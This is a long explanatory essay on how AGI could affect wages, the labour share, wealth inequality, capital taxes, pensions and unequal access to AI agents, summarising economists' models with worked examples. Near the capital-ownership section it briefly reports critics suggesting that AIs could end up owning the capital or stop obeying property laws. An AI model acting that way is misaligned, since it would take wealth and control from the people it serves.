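The dates are only illustrative. With 10¹⁸ operations for each brain, the limit would reach 1 per cent about 13 years later. More efficient software would bring that date forward, because replacing a person would take less compute. The formula also leaves out land, buildings and other capital, which is one reason the actual labour share is already far below 99.99 per cent.

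Pay can rise even if labour's share of income becomes tiny. If a country's income grew from 100 to 10,000 while its wage bill grew from 60 to 100, the labour share would fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, but workers would earn two-thirds more. Most of the remaining income would go to the owners of the compute.

### Could people go back to the old economy?

To prove that total wages would not fall, Restrepo imagines a representative 1 per cent of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things as people did before. They would produce 1 per cent of what the whole workforce used to produce. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, the move would increase total output, and in an efficient economy they would already have moved. So workers as a group must earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

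The result applies to total wages, and individual workers could still lose a great deal. A surgeon paid for a scarce skill might end up earning only the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. The speed of the change would depend on what limited automation. If compute were scarce, machines would take over gradually and total wages would rise throughout. If compute were plentiful and firms were waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough could suddenly cut some people's pay. In that case, wages always drop when machines learn the last task that required a particular skill.

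The weak point of the proof is its assumption that the zone needs nothing except people. Real workers would also need fields, electricity and somewhere to live, and they would have to bid for these against the owners of AI. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if other resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that wages and the returns to land would still rise combined, but workers who rent could still be worse off.

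### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett begins with the resources that investment cannot increase. Output in his example depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital (K) and land (W):

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

AGI workers count as labour because they can replace people in any job. The wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × Y/L.

With a, b and c set at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, wages would fall by 84 per cent if AGI multiplied the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changed. If capital also grew a hundredfold, output would rise only about 63-fold, because the amount of land would stay the same, and wages would fall by 37 per cent. A 58 per cent improvement in technology would then return wages to their original level.

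Wages therefore depend on whether technology raises them faster than crowding lowers them. Barnett thinks technology may well have the stronger effect for many years, since AGI would speed up research and construction. The short-run danger is that machine workers could multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

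In the long run he is more pessimistic, because technology cannot improve for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, more machine workers would have to share the same land and energy, much as growing populations did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long then, because people starved and labour became scarce. But a machine worker needs only energy, which might cost much less than feeding a person. Landowners could also earn more from data centres than from crops, which would make food more expensive while wages fell.

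In January 2025 Barnett estimated a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He calls these estimates guesses and did not derive them from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. He is fairly optimistic about living standards, because people might also receive dividends, government support or charity.

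The 20-year figure is harder to defend than the general argument. Barnett thinks technology is still far from its physical limits, so wages would collapse by 2045 only if the number of machine workers grew faster than factories, power stations and research. That could happen, but AGI would first have to arrive and spread through the economy.

### The assumptions that separate them

Restrepo assumes that compute, including the energy that machines need, can grow without limit. If people and compute both doubled, output would double. Barnett assumes that the supply of land and energy is fixed, so output would less than double if everything else doubled. Suppose that a worker earns $100 a day in both cases because that is what replacing their work would cost. The worker lives comfortably if food and housing cost $50 a day, but goes hungry if AI companies have bid them up to $120.

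Both forecasts could also come true, one after the other. Wages might rise for decades while energy is easy to expand and technology improves, then fall once energy can no longer be expanded and technology can no longer improve.

Bara questions a premise they share. Machines need far more compute to handle objects and move around than to do mathematics, although people find the physical tasks easy. If machines could never do one essential kind of physical work, workers would keep a constant share of income, which is half in Bara's example, where physical and mental work have equal weight. The share falls to zero if machines can do all physical work but need a great deal of compute for it, and compute keeps growing. In the example, human mental work ends after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, but these dates mean little because the example has only half a million workers and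 treats a figure for operations per second as a yearly total.

### Comparative advantage and scarce compute

Many economists answer fears about wages with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds even if AI is better at everything. Smith's version, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), depends on compute being limited. In Smith's example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200, but the compute that runs the AI doctor could instead do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human keeps the job.

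In the same example, the doctor can earn no more than it would cost to replace them with AI. The AI is five times as productive, so it needs a fifth of a unit of compute to do an hour of the doctor's work. That compute is worth $400 in engineering, so a doctor paid $200 an hour is cheaper. But if data centres became so plentiful that the last unit of compute earned only $500 in its best remaining use, replacing the doctor for an hour would cost $100, and the hourly wage could be no higher.

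Smith replies that this will not happen, because abundant AI makes society richer and raises demand for whatever AI does best. On that view, the value of compute rises without limit. In Restrepo's model, it falls as supply grows and then levels off above zero, which is enough to keep wages positive but not to keep them rising. The evidence is mixed. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell described decades of falling computing costs as the value of computation halving every 18 months. But Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made it more useful. That supports Smith's view for now, while chips are scarce and people still do most work.

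Comparative advantage does not guarantee that any job will be done only by people. Restrepo notes that when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country may produce every good and set all the prices, and people in an AGI economy would be in the tiny country's position.

Employing people might also cost companies more than it saves, even before wages. Patel suggests that companies will organise production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than humans and communicate in ways people cannot follow. AIs would then have to check people's work, which reverses the review costs in the threshold formula. If a person's work saved $20 of compute but an AI needed $25 of compute to explain the job and check the result, nobody would hire that person at any wage.

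Smith is more cautious than his essay's title suggests. His argument holds only if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute does, but energy and land do not, since people need those too. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but the land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other uses. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith said it could be read as a case for restricting data centres' use of land and energy. He doubts that energy will be the main constraint, because chip factories are expensive and difficult to build. His position is much closer to Barnett's than the usual debate over comparative advantage suggests.

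### Whether customers will pay for a person

A different defence is that people will want some services from other people, however good the machines become. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where the human is part of what the customer buys. As automation makes other goods cheap, households have more to spend on such services. Something similar happened when machines transformed farming, whose share of American workers fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. Imas cites research attributing over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

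Imas and colleagues also tested how people value art prints. People told that a print was the only copy valued it 44 per cent more if a human had made it, but only 21 per cent more if AI had. Imas predicts that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, but does not predict that the labour share will stay as high as it is now.

Rich people spend more on human services than poor people of the same period, but Trammell reasonably objects that societies have become hundreds of times richer since the Middle Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. People keep inventing other things to buy. A Mongolian in 1400 who considered only horses, yurts, yoghurt and singers might have expected rich descendants to spend everything on singers. Imas accepts that new machine-made goods could crowd out human services in the same way, and says nobody has collected the data needed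 to settle the question.

The most direct experiment is discouraging for human producers. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had amateurs and creative professionals design simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games on its own, with a single instruction and no chance to test them. Participants then bid their own money to play. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs' games. The professionals also did worse than the AI in a later study. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when participants did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The gap between those two leads was too small to distinguish from chance.

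Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help. The designers had expected to win and changed their minds only after reading the AI's ideas.

These were one-minute games by strangers, and AI wrote the code for all of them. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might care more about a producer they know, and that the finding may not apply to star musicians or authors. The result is also weak evidence about nursing or therapy, where the customer meets the worker. But it suggests that a "made by humans" label will not protect ordinary creative jobs.

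Even a preference for human workers might only raise the ceiling on wages. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. If enough compute can make up for the absence of a human, α is high but finite and wages still have a ceiling. The ceiling disappears only if some customers would refuse the AI no matter how cheap or good it was.

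In that case workers' share of income would depend on how much customers spent on services provided by humans. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 5 per cent of all income on these services, the labour share would fall from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, but total wages would be more than eight times as high as before.

### When lower-skilled workers become redundant

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) finds that people would be displaced from work, as horses were, only if three things were true at the same time: AI works without human help, there is more compute than there are problems to use it on, and turning new needs into problems that AI can attempt is too expensive.

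The last condition matters most in his model. Suppose that solving a problem is worth $100 and AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so a problem given to AI is worth $80. Somebody first has to specify the job, provide the data and arrange for checking. If that preparation costs $50, firms keep creating problems until all the compute is in use, and compute earns the remaining $30 on each. Human time then has value because it saves compute. If preparation costs $90, nobody creates new problems, some compute stands idle and the price of compute falls to zero. People who know less than the AI lose their work, while those who know more still handle the cases it cannot solve. The income goes to whoever controls the existing problems.

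If every problem still needs a person, cheap compute instead leaves everyone with work and all the income going to labour. Pay also becomes more equal, because free AI makes expert knowledge less valuable. Garicano thinks radiology is in this position. AI beat radiologists on some tests by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels in 2025, partly because hospitals still wanted a person to take responsibility.

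Rising rents for AI chips suggest that the world has not yet run short of problems for AI to work on. AI may also make it cheaper to define and check new problems, which would keep compute scarce. But the people who now define and check them would lose that work, and Garicano's result shows only that wages would stay above zero, not that people could live on them.

### When layoffs reduce customers' spending

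All these models assume that somebody buys what the machines produce. Workers are also customers, and each company has little reason to consider the spending that disappears when it lays people off.

Suppose ten similar companies sell to the same population. A task costs $100 in wages or $60 if AI does it, so automating it saves $40. The displaced worker replaces a fifth of the lost income and would have spent three-quarters of the rest at these ten companies. Their combined sales fall by $60, but the company that automated the task loses only $6 of that and gains $34 overall. If all ten automate one task each, every company saves $40 and loses $60 in sales. They would all be better off if none had automated, but any company that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would miss the savings.

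Falling wages do not solve the problem. At a wage of $80, automating a task saves a company $20 and cuts spending by $48, but the company bears less than $5 of that loss, so it still automates. Companies stop only when the wage drops below about $64, barely above the price of the AI. Workers then keep their jobs but have lost more than a third of their pay. A tax on profits would not change the decision, because it takes the same proportion whether or not a company automates. A tax of $54 on each automated task would change it, because the company would then pay for the sales its rivals lose.

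The main weakness of this argument is that the money goes to company owners and AI suppliers, who may spend it elsewhere or invest it. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that the whole economy would shrink only if the owners of capital had bought everything they wanted and stopped investing, which is hard to imagine while new data centres earn high returns. The trap is more plausible for shops and local services whose customers are the people losing their jobs. Its clearest sign would be mass layoffs and falling profits together, but in October 2026 American layoffs were still near historic lows.

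## Ownership of capital and the gap between rich and poor households

When a company replaces a worker with AI, income moves from wages to the owners of the company, the AI supplier and the data centres. Many households have income from both wages and capital, so the same change can reduce one and raise the other. AI could therefore narrow the gap between high and low wages while widening the gap between rich and poor households.

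The table shows how a 20 per cent fall in wages and a doubling of capital income would affect a household with few assets and one with many.

| | Wages | Capital income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few assets, before | $60,000 | $3,000 | $63,000 |
| Few assets, after | $48,000 | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Many assets, before | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Many assets, after | $80,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |

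Relative wages do not change, but the richer household's total income rises from 3.2 times the poorer one's to 5.2 times. The gap would widen even if AI removed the difference in wages. If the richer household's wages fell to the poorer household's $60,000, their total incomes would be $260,000 and $66,000, so the richer household would still have almost four times as much.

To make up for a 20 per cent wage cut, the richer household needs 20 per cent more capital income, while the poorer household needs five times as much as before.

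### Why highly paid workers could lose wages and gain wealth

In the IMF working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) estimated these effects for Britain. They used a survey that recorded the occupations, earnings and assets of 28,588 employees between 2016 and early 2020. They ranked occupations by how much AI's abilities overlap with those the work requires, and classed the top 30 per cent, measured by hours worked, as exposed.

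About 60 per cent of workers near the top of the income range had jobs exposed to AI, compared with 15 per cent near the bottom. Earlier automation of routine work had exposed lower-paid workers more. But the best-paid workers also owned the most wealth, and they kept more of it in assets that AI might make more valuable, such as shares.

In the researchers' model, the wage in each part of the income range is proportional to (1 − α) × Y, where α is the share of tasks that capital does there and Y is the output of the whole economy. AI raises both. Suppose output grows by 10 per cent and capital's share of tasks in well-paid work rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Wages there fall by about 8 per cent, while wages in low-paid work rise by 10 per cent if capital's share there does not change. Companies also want more capital, and because savers cannot supply it without limit, its owners earn a higher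 return.

Rockall and her co-authors measured the results with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything. The table compares routine automation between 1980 and 2014 with three versions of the model for AI between 2014 and 2048.

| | Routine automation | AI replaces tasks | AI also assists workers | Firms choose how much AI to use |
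|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.1 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.9 | +7.2 | +7.2 | +13.7 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Wage gaps barely narrow when AI assists workers as well as replacing them, because the jobs where it helps most are mostly well paid. When firms choose how much AI to adopt, they use more of it, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more money. This makes wages more equal but wealth much less equal.

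The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. For the first two versions, Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as routine automation had. Nobody in the model can change occupation or lose a job outright, and there are no new kinds of work. Only a tenth of households can invest in productive capital, which may exaggerate the rise in wealth inequality in a country where many workers own shares through a pension. Still, wealth inequality rose by about seven points or more in every version, while the effect on wages depended heavily on the assumptions.

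### Who owns American shares

The bottom half of US households by wealth owned 1.1 per cent of household-held shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*. The next 40 per cent of households owned 11.6 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's matching series for the 50th to 90th percentiles. The richest tenth owned the remaining 87 per cent or so.

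These percentages and the Federal Reserve's dollar figures for the top 1 per cent and the next 9 per cent together give the value of each group's holdings in the third quarter of 2025 and how much that value had risen since the first quarter.

| Households by wealth | Share of the total | Value | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | $28.3 trillion | $5.0 trillion |
| Next 9% | 37% | $20.9 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
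| Next 40% | 12% | $6.5 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| Bottom half | 1% | $0.6 trillion | $0.1–0.2 trillion |

The country has about 130 million households, so the average rise was nearly $4 million for a household in the top 1 per cent and roughly $2,000 for one in the bottom half.

AI companies were an important cause of the rise but not the only one. CBS News attributed the strong stock market of 2025 "in large part" to investment in AI, but the rise also partly reflects a weak start to the year. The Federal Reserve's figures do not separate AI companies from others, so they show who benefits when shares rise for any reason.

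Rising share prices concentrate wealth even when nobody buys or sells, because shares make up a larger part of rich households' wealth. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Second World War. The richest tenth of that group received about half of its gains. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* shows that the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent rose by $2.6 trillion in the year to early 2026, with shares and funds accounting for $2.0 trillion of the increase.

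Most of the concentration in share ownership, however, came before the AI boom, which has so far made existing owners richer much more than it has changed who owns shares. The 40 per cent of households just above the middle owned 21 per cent of shares in 2002 and 11 per cent in 2019. This rose to 12.4 per cent by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and has since slipped to 11.6 per cent.

These gains could reverse. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. The richest 0.1 per cent lost about $350 billion on their shares and funds in the first quarter of 2026. A crash would narrow the wealth gap for a while, but it could also put people out of work.

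In a theoretical paper, Caballero (2026) argues that high valuations can lead companies to build so much AI capital that income shifts permanently to its owners, even if share prices later fall. The data centres would still be there after a crash, although their first investors might have lost money.

### If capital can replace labour completely

The most discussed forecast of extreme inequality is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay Trammell and Patel published in December 2025. It revives an argument by the economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated economy.

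They use hammers to illustrate the historical limit on inequality. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two. As rich people accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less, and workers became more valuable because hammers were plentiful. Saving by the rich therefore raised wages and kept capital's share of income from growing.

Whether this limit holds depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If capital per worker rises by 1 per cent, the return on capital falls by 1/σ per cent relative to wages, so the ratio of capital income to wage income changes by about 1 − 1/σ per cent. The ratio falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

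Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of national income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. The effect on capital's share depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 49 per cent, and after ten doublings it is above 95 per cent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect σ to rise above 1 once robots and computers can do any job, because more machines would no longer need more workers.

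Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 42 for income before taxes and benefits and 75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, income would become about as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of about 75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 63, for South Africa in 2014.

Households own different mixes of assets. Property makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. The Gini coefficient for ownership of listed shares alone is probably well over 90 out of 100. Ordinary savers also cannot invest in some of the fastest-growing companies while those companies are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

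Small differences in returns would then matter a great deal over time. If one fortune grows at 8 per cent a year and another household's savings grow at 5 per cent, the ratio between them increases about 17-fold in a century. Heirs could still waste their fortunes in a fully automated economy, but poor people could no longer grow rich through work, as some have in the past.

This forecast concerns the gap between people, and it could come true without anyone becoming poorer. In a follow-up essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell writes that wages rise in the most straightforward models once machines can do everything. As in Restrepo's model, labour's share of income could shrink towards zero while workers earned more than they do today.

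### Whether returns would stay high enough

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes that a rising capital share of income will necessarily approach 100 per cent. Albrecht points out that people stop adding capital when the return no longer covers its loss of value and the reward they want for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year. Capital's share could approach 100 per cent through accumulation only if returns stayed above that level however many machines already existed. Otherwise, it might stop at 70 or 80 per cent.

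This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but a less extreme outcome would still be a huge change. If capital's share settled at 80 per cent, labour's share would fall from about 60 per cent to 20, and national income would have to triple to keep total wages where they are. The 30 per cent loss of value also reflects today's fast-changing hardware, and it might fall if progress slowed.

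Returns also depend on how much rich people save. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that some rich people seem slow to lose interest in accumulating more. They might save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so the habits of the average rich person would matter less and less. Imas answered that if people had nearly all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would spend more, which could keep others employed. Caballero takes a position between the two, concluding that heavy saving by capital owners gradually lowers interest rates, but that the economy can stay in a state where capital is abundant and its owners receive a much larger share of income.

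Competition could limit profits too. Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* argues that shortages will keep moving, for example from chips to energy to data centres, so no single company can capture all the gains. That seems right, and Trammell and Patel themselves note that most of the growth from railways went to people who shipped goods rather than to railway owners. But a rich household that owns shares in every company doesn't need to know which one will win. Competition helps people without shares only if it lowers prices or raises wages.

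Land is a different kind of limit because saving cannot produce more of it. Albrecht points out that if robot factories eventually ran short of land or energy, returns on machines would fall. The income would then go to landowners, so inequality would depend on who owned the land. Trammell and Patel expect this to take a long time, since natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income today.

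Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their property. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, argues that AIs able to do every job would also be the best investors, and would end up with the capital if the law let them own it. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* likewise questions whether such powerful AI would still obey the property laws of 2025, and whether ownership would matter if machines met everyone's material needs. One answer is that wealth can buy political power, which would stay scarce even if goods were abundant.

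### Taxes on capital, consumption and land

Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. An inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and roughly half of what they leave is money they had not managed to spend before they died.

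Countries would have to coordinate their taxes on capital because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new money in the lower-tax country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, this takes a year or less. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories, since they would not need skilled workers nearby.

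Albrecht's main criticism is that workers could end up paying the tax even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means a machine has to earn 10 per cent before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. This argument is strong while most people live on wages, but weaker in the economy Trammell and Patel describe, where wages are a tiny part of income and the revenue could support everyone. They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today.

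Rockall and her co-authors tested a 15 per cent tax on capital, with the revenue paid out equally as a basic income. In the version of their model where firms choose how much AI to use, the tax lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and left the poorest households better off. But average wages fell by 12 per cent and output by 27 per cent, which would leave the economy about 12 per cent smaller than before AI arrived. The size of the loss depends heavily on how readily firms in the model give up machines, so the result is more a warning that such a tax could reduce output than an estimate of how much it would do so in any real country.

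A flat tax on consumption would discourage saving less than a tax on capital, because people pay it whether they spend now or later. The tax could also reduce differences in living standards if the state shared the revenue equally. In an economy that had grown a hundredfold, a tax worth 1 per cent of output would raise as much as the entire economy produces today. But somebody who saved nearly everything would pay little tax for decades while their fortune, and the influence it brings, kept growing. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to tax capital, though a government concerned only with living standards would have good reason to tax consumption.

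Taxing land avoids the two main problems, because landowners cannot move land abroad or produce less of it. But the tax cannot raise more than land and other resources earn, so at present it could bring in only about 5 per cent of income.

### Pensions and public purchases of shares

Pensions already spread ownership more widely than share accounts do. The Federal Reserve counts workplace retirement accounts separately from directly held shares. Households in the top 1 per cent but below the top 0.1 per cent own about 27 per cent of shares and funds but only 10.6 per cent of the money in defined-contribution pensions.

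Whether a pension gives workers a stake in AI's profits depends on its type. In a defined-contribution pension, the worker owns a pot of investments. If the pot holds $60,000 in shares and they rise by half, the worker gains $30,000. In a defined-benefit pension, the employer promises a fixed income, so the worker gains nothing from the rise but is protected if shares crash. Moving more workers into defined-contribution pensions would give them a stake in AI's profits but expose them to more risk. Neither type would help people with irregular work or no work very much.

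A government could also buy shares for everyone, a policy called universal basic capital. Trammell suggested in the interview with Patel that the state could pay for them with a broad tax, such as one on consumption, rather than seize part of a few famous companies. The policy would redistribute wealth because rich households would pay more of the tax while everyone would receive the same number of shares. Buying the shares at the market price redistributes nothing by itself, because the sellers receive their full value.

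A 3 per cent tax on $20 trillion of consumer spending would raise $600 billion a year. If the government used that money to give 130 million households equal amounts of shares, each would receive about $4,600 worth a year. The household with few assets in the earlier example lost $9,000 of yearly income. If it reinvested all its returns, it would need about 22 years to replace that income at a return of 5 per cent, or 11 years at 10 per cent, and longer after counting the tax it pays. High returns would widen the gap between owners and everyone else, but they would also make this policy work faster.

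Imas sees an advantage in shares over a basic income because households would own the shares, whereas a later government could stop paying a basic income to people who had no other way to live. But shares are too slow to help somebody who loses a job this year, while a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could help at once. Imas expects governments to need several such policies together.

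Choosing which shares to buy is also difficult. A government might buy shares in today's leading AI companies just before a robotics firm overtakes them. A fund that holds the whole stock market reduces this risk but excludes companies that are still private. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to list their shares and for small savers to pool their money.

Wide ownership would also last only if people kept their shares. A family with debts might sell them within a week, and in a fully automated economy it could never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Patel think governments might therefore have to limit how quickly people can spend what they own, as many already do with pensions.

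## Unequal access to AI agents

A household without shares can still benefit from AI by using it. An agent could help a cleaner start a business or contest a medical bill, just as it could help a banker. But richer people and firms may be able to afford better agents, or more of them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen and what might prevent it. They offer a framework but no new measurements, and they acknowledge that the technologies most likely to cause the problem are largely unmeasured.

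### One agent, a better agent or a thousand

Some people may have no agent at all. Free access to a language model is not enough, because an agent also needs software that connects it to files, websites and other programs, and somebody has to know how to set it up. Other people will have an agent that is less intelligent, slower or less reliable than their neighbour's, or that lacks access to useful data and tools. An agent's disposition matters too, since an aggressive agent may haggle well but annoy customers. A company may also run thousands of agents while an individual runs one.

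These advantages multiply. If a company's agents succeed twice as often as an individual's and the company gives them ten times as many tasks, it gets twenty times as much finished work. Skill also matters, because some people get more out of the same agent than others.

Sharp and colleagues think agents could divide people more than earlier digital tools did. A faster computer helped its owner do more in an hour, but the owner still had to spend that hour working. An agent can pursue a goal while its owner sleeps, so how much a person can get done depends less on time and more on money. Agents also deal directly with other agents, and Sharp and colleagues cite studies of automated bargaining in which a seller's stronger agent consistently outperformed a buyer's weaker one.

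The harm from having a worse agent depends on the task. A person claiming a housing benefit needs an agent that fills in the form correctly, and loses nothing if a richer person has a more capable one. But when a tenant's agent negotiates rent with a landlord's agent, the tenant may pay more whenever the landlord's agent is better, even if both are very good.

### What subscriptions buy

The table compares the main plans that three leading AI companies sold to individuals in late 2026.

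| Plan | Price a month | Best model | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text chats |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol in chat, GPT-6 Astra for agents | Limited |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Astra | Rises with price |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Chosen automatically | Limited |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon, with Carbon in Search | 4 times Free |
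| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 or 20 times Pro |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus | Standard |
| Claude Max or Ultra | $100 or $200 | Fable | 5 or 10 times Pro each week |

Free users can chat a great deal but get much less help from agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* promises them unlimited everyday text chats, with advertisements in some countries. These chats use only Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes as the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic leaves its coding agent, its research tool and scheduled tasks out of the free plan. OpenAI, however, lets free users run its coding agent, Codex, on a mid-range model.

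A $20-a-month subscription narrows the gap in quality a lot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers can use Astra, the model behind the company's most expensive plans, for agent work but not for ordinary chat. Anthropic's Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable.

More expensive plans mostly provide more usage and greater speed. Anthropic prices its plans in proportion to the weekly usage they allow, so Ultra costs ten times as much as Pro and allows ten times the usage. Google's *Get more out of Gemini* lists a bulk discount, with one plan allowing twenty times the usage of Pro for ten times the price. That plan allows 80 times as much usage as the free one. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes a new $500 plan that adds an "Ultrafast" mode for Astra, which uses up the subscriber's allowance eight times as quickly.

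A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, or 0.4 per cent of the $63,000 income of the previous section's household with few assets. A $200 plan would take 3.8 per cent of that income, but only 1.2 per cent of the richer household's $200,000. Most American households could therefore afford a good agent, but even the $20 plan costs a new recruit in a Manila call centre about a day's pay each month.

Companies can buy far more AI use than any individual plan allows. OpenAI charges large customers by the token. Its prices range from 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $10 and $50 for Astra. A task that uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost 15 cents with Luna and $15 with Astra, before discounts for reused text. A company that gave Astra a thousand such tasks a day would spend $15,000 daily, or 30 times the monthly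 price of OpenAI's top personal plan. The number of agents probably differs more between companies and individuals than among individual subscribers.

### How long the best models stay expensive

If cheap models soon match expensive ones, any gap in quality will be temporary. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. In August 2025 it found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

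The models on that card were open-weight, which means their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone may download and run them. Many companies can host the same model, so they compete for users who never download it. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million input tokens and 42 cents per million output tokens for V3.2, its leading open-weight model at the time. The task that costs $15 with Astra would have cost about 32 cents. But running V3.2 privately requires a server with several high-end chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sharp and colleagues make the general point that open weights remove one barrier but leave the cost of computing and the need for expertise.

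OpenAI's prices have fallen quickly too. By the end of October 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released that summer.

Subscribers to cheap plans do not always benefit, however. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro plan as a promotion and withdrew it on 19 July 2026. Google removed its Pro models from its $5 plan starting 13 November, according to *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13* (Bhatia, 2026). But it gave more subscribers access to its strongest model, Carbon. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 11 November that $100 subscribers could now use Carbon in the Gemini app and in Search. By early December Google was also offering it in Search to $20 subscribers. Over the same weeks the introductory price for developers was due to double, to $4 and $20 per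 million tokens.

A delay of 6 to 12 months matters because agents now improve a great deal in that time. In July 2026, the best agent could finish about one in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while somebody nine months behind would have had an agent that finished one in forty. The delay may also be longer for freelance projects than for the tests Epoch AI used, because small models often do better on standard tests than on long, messy projects.

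Sharp and colleagues expect diminishing returns for many tasks, so a cheap agent will be good enough even when a better one exists. This seems right for letters, forms and simple websites. It is less reassuring for competitive tasks, where people who can pay for the newest model stay months ahead, year after year.

### Who uses AI so far

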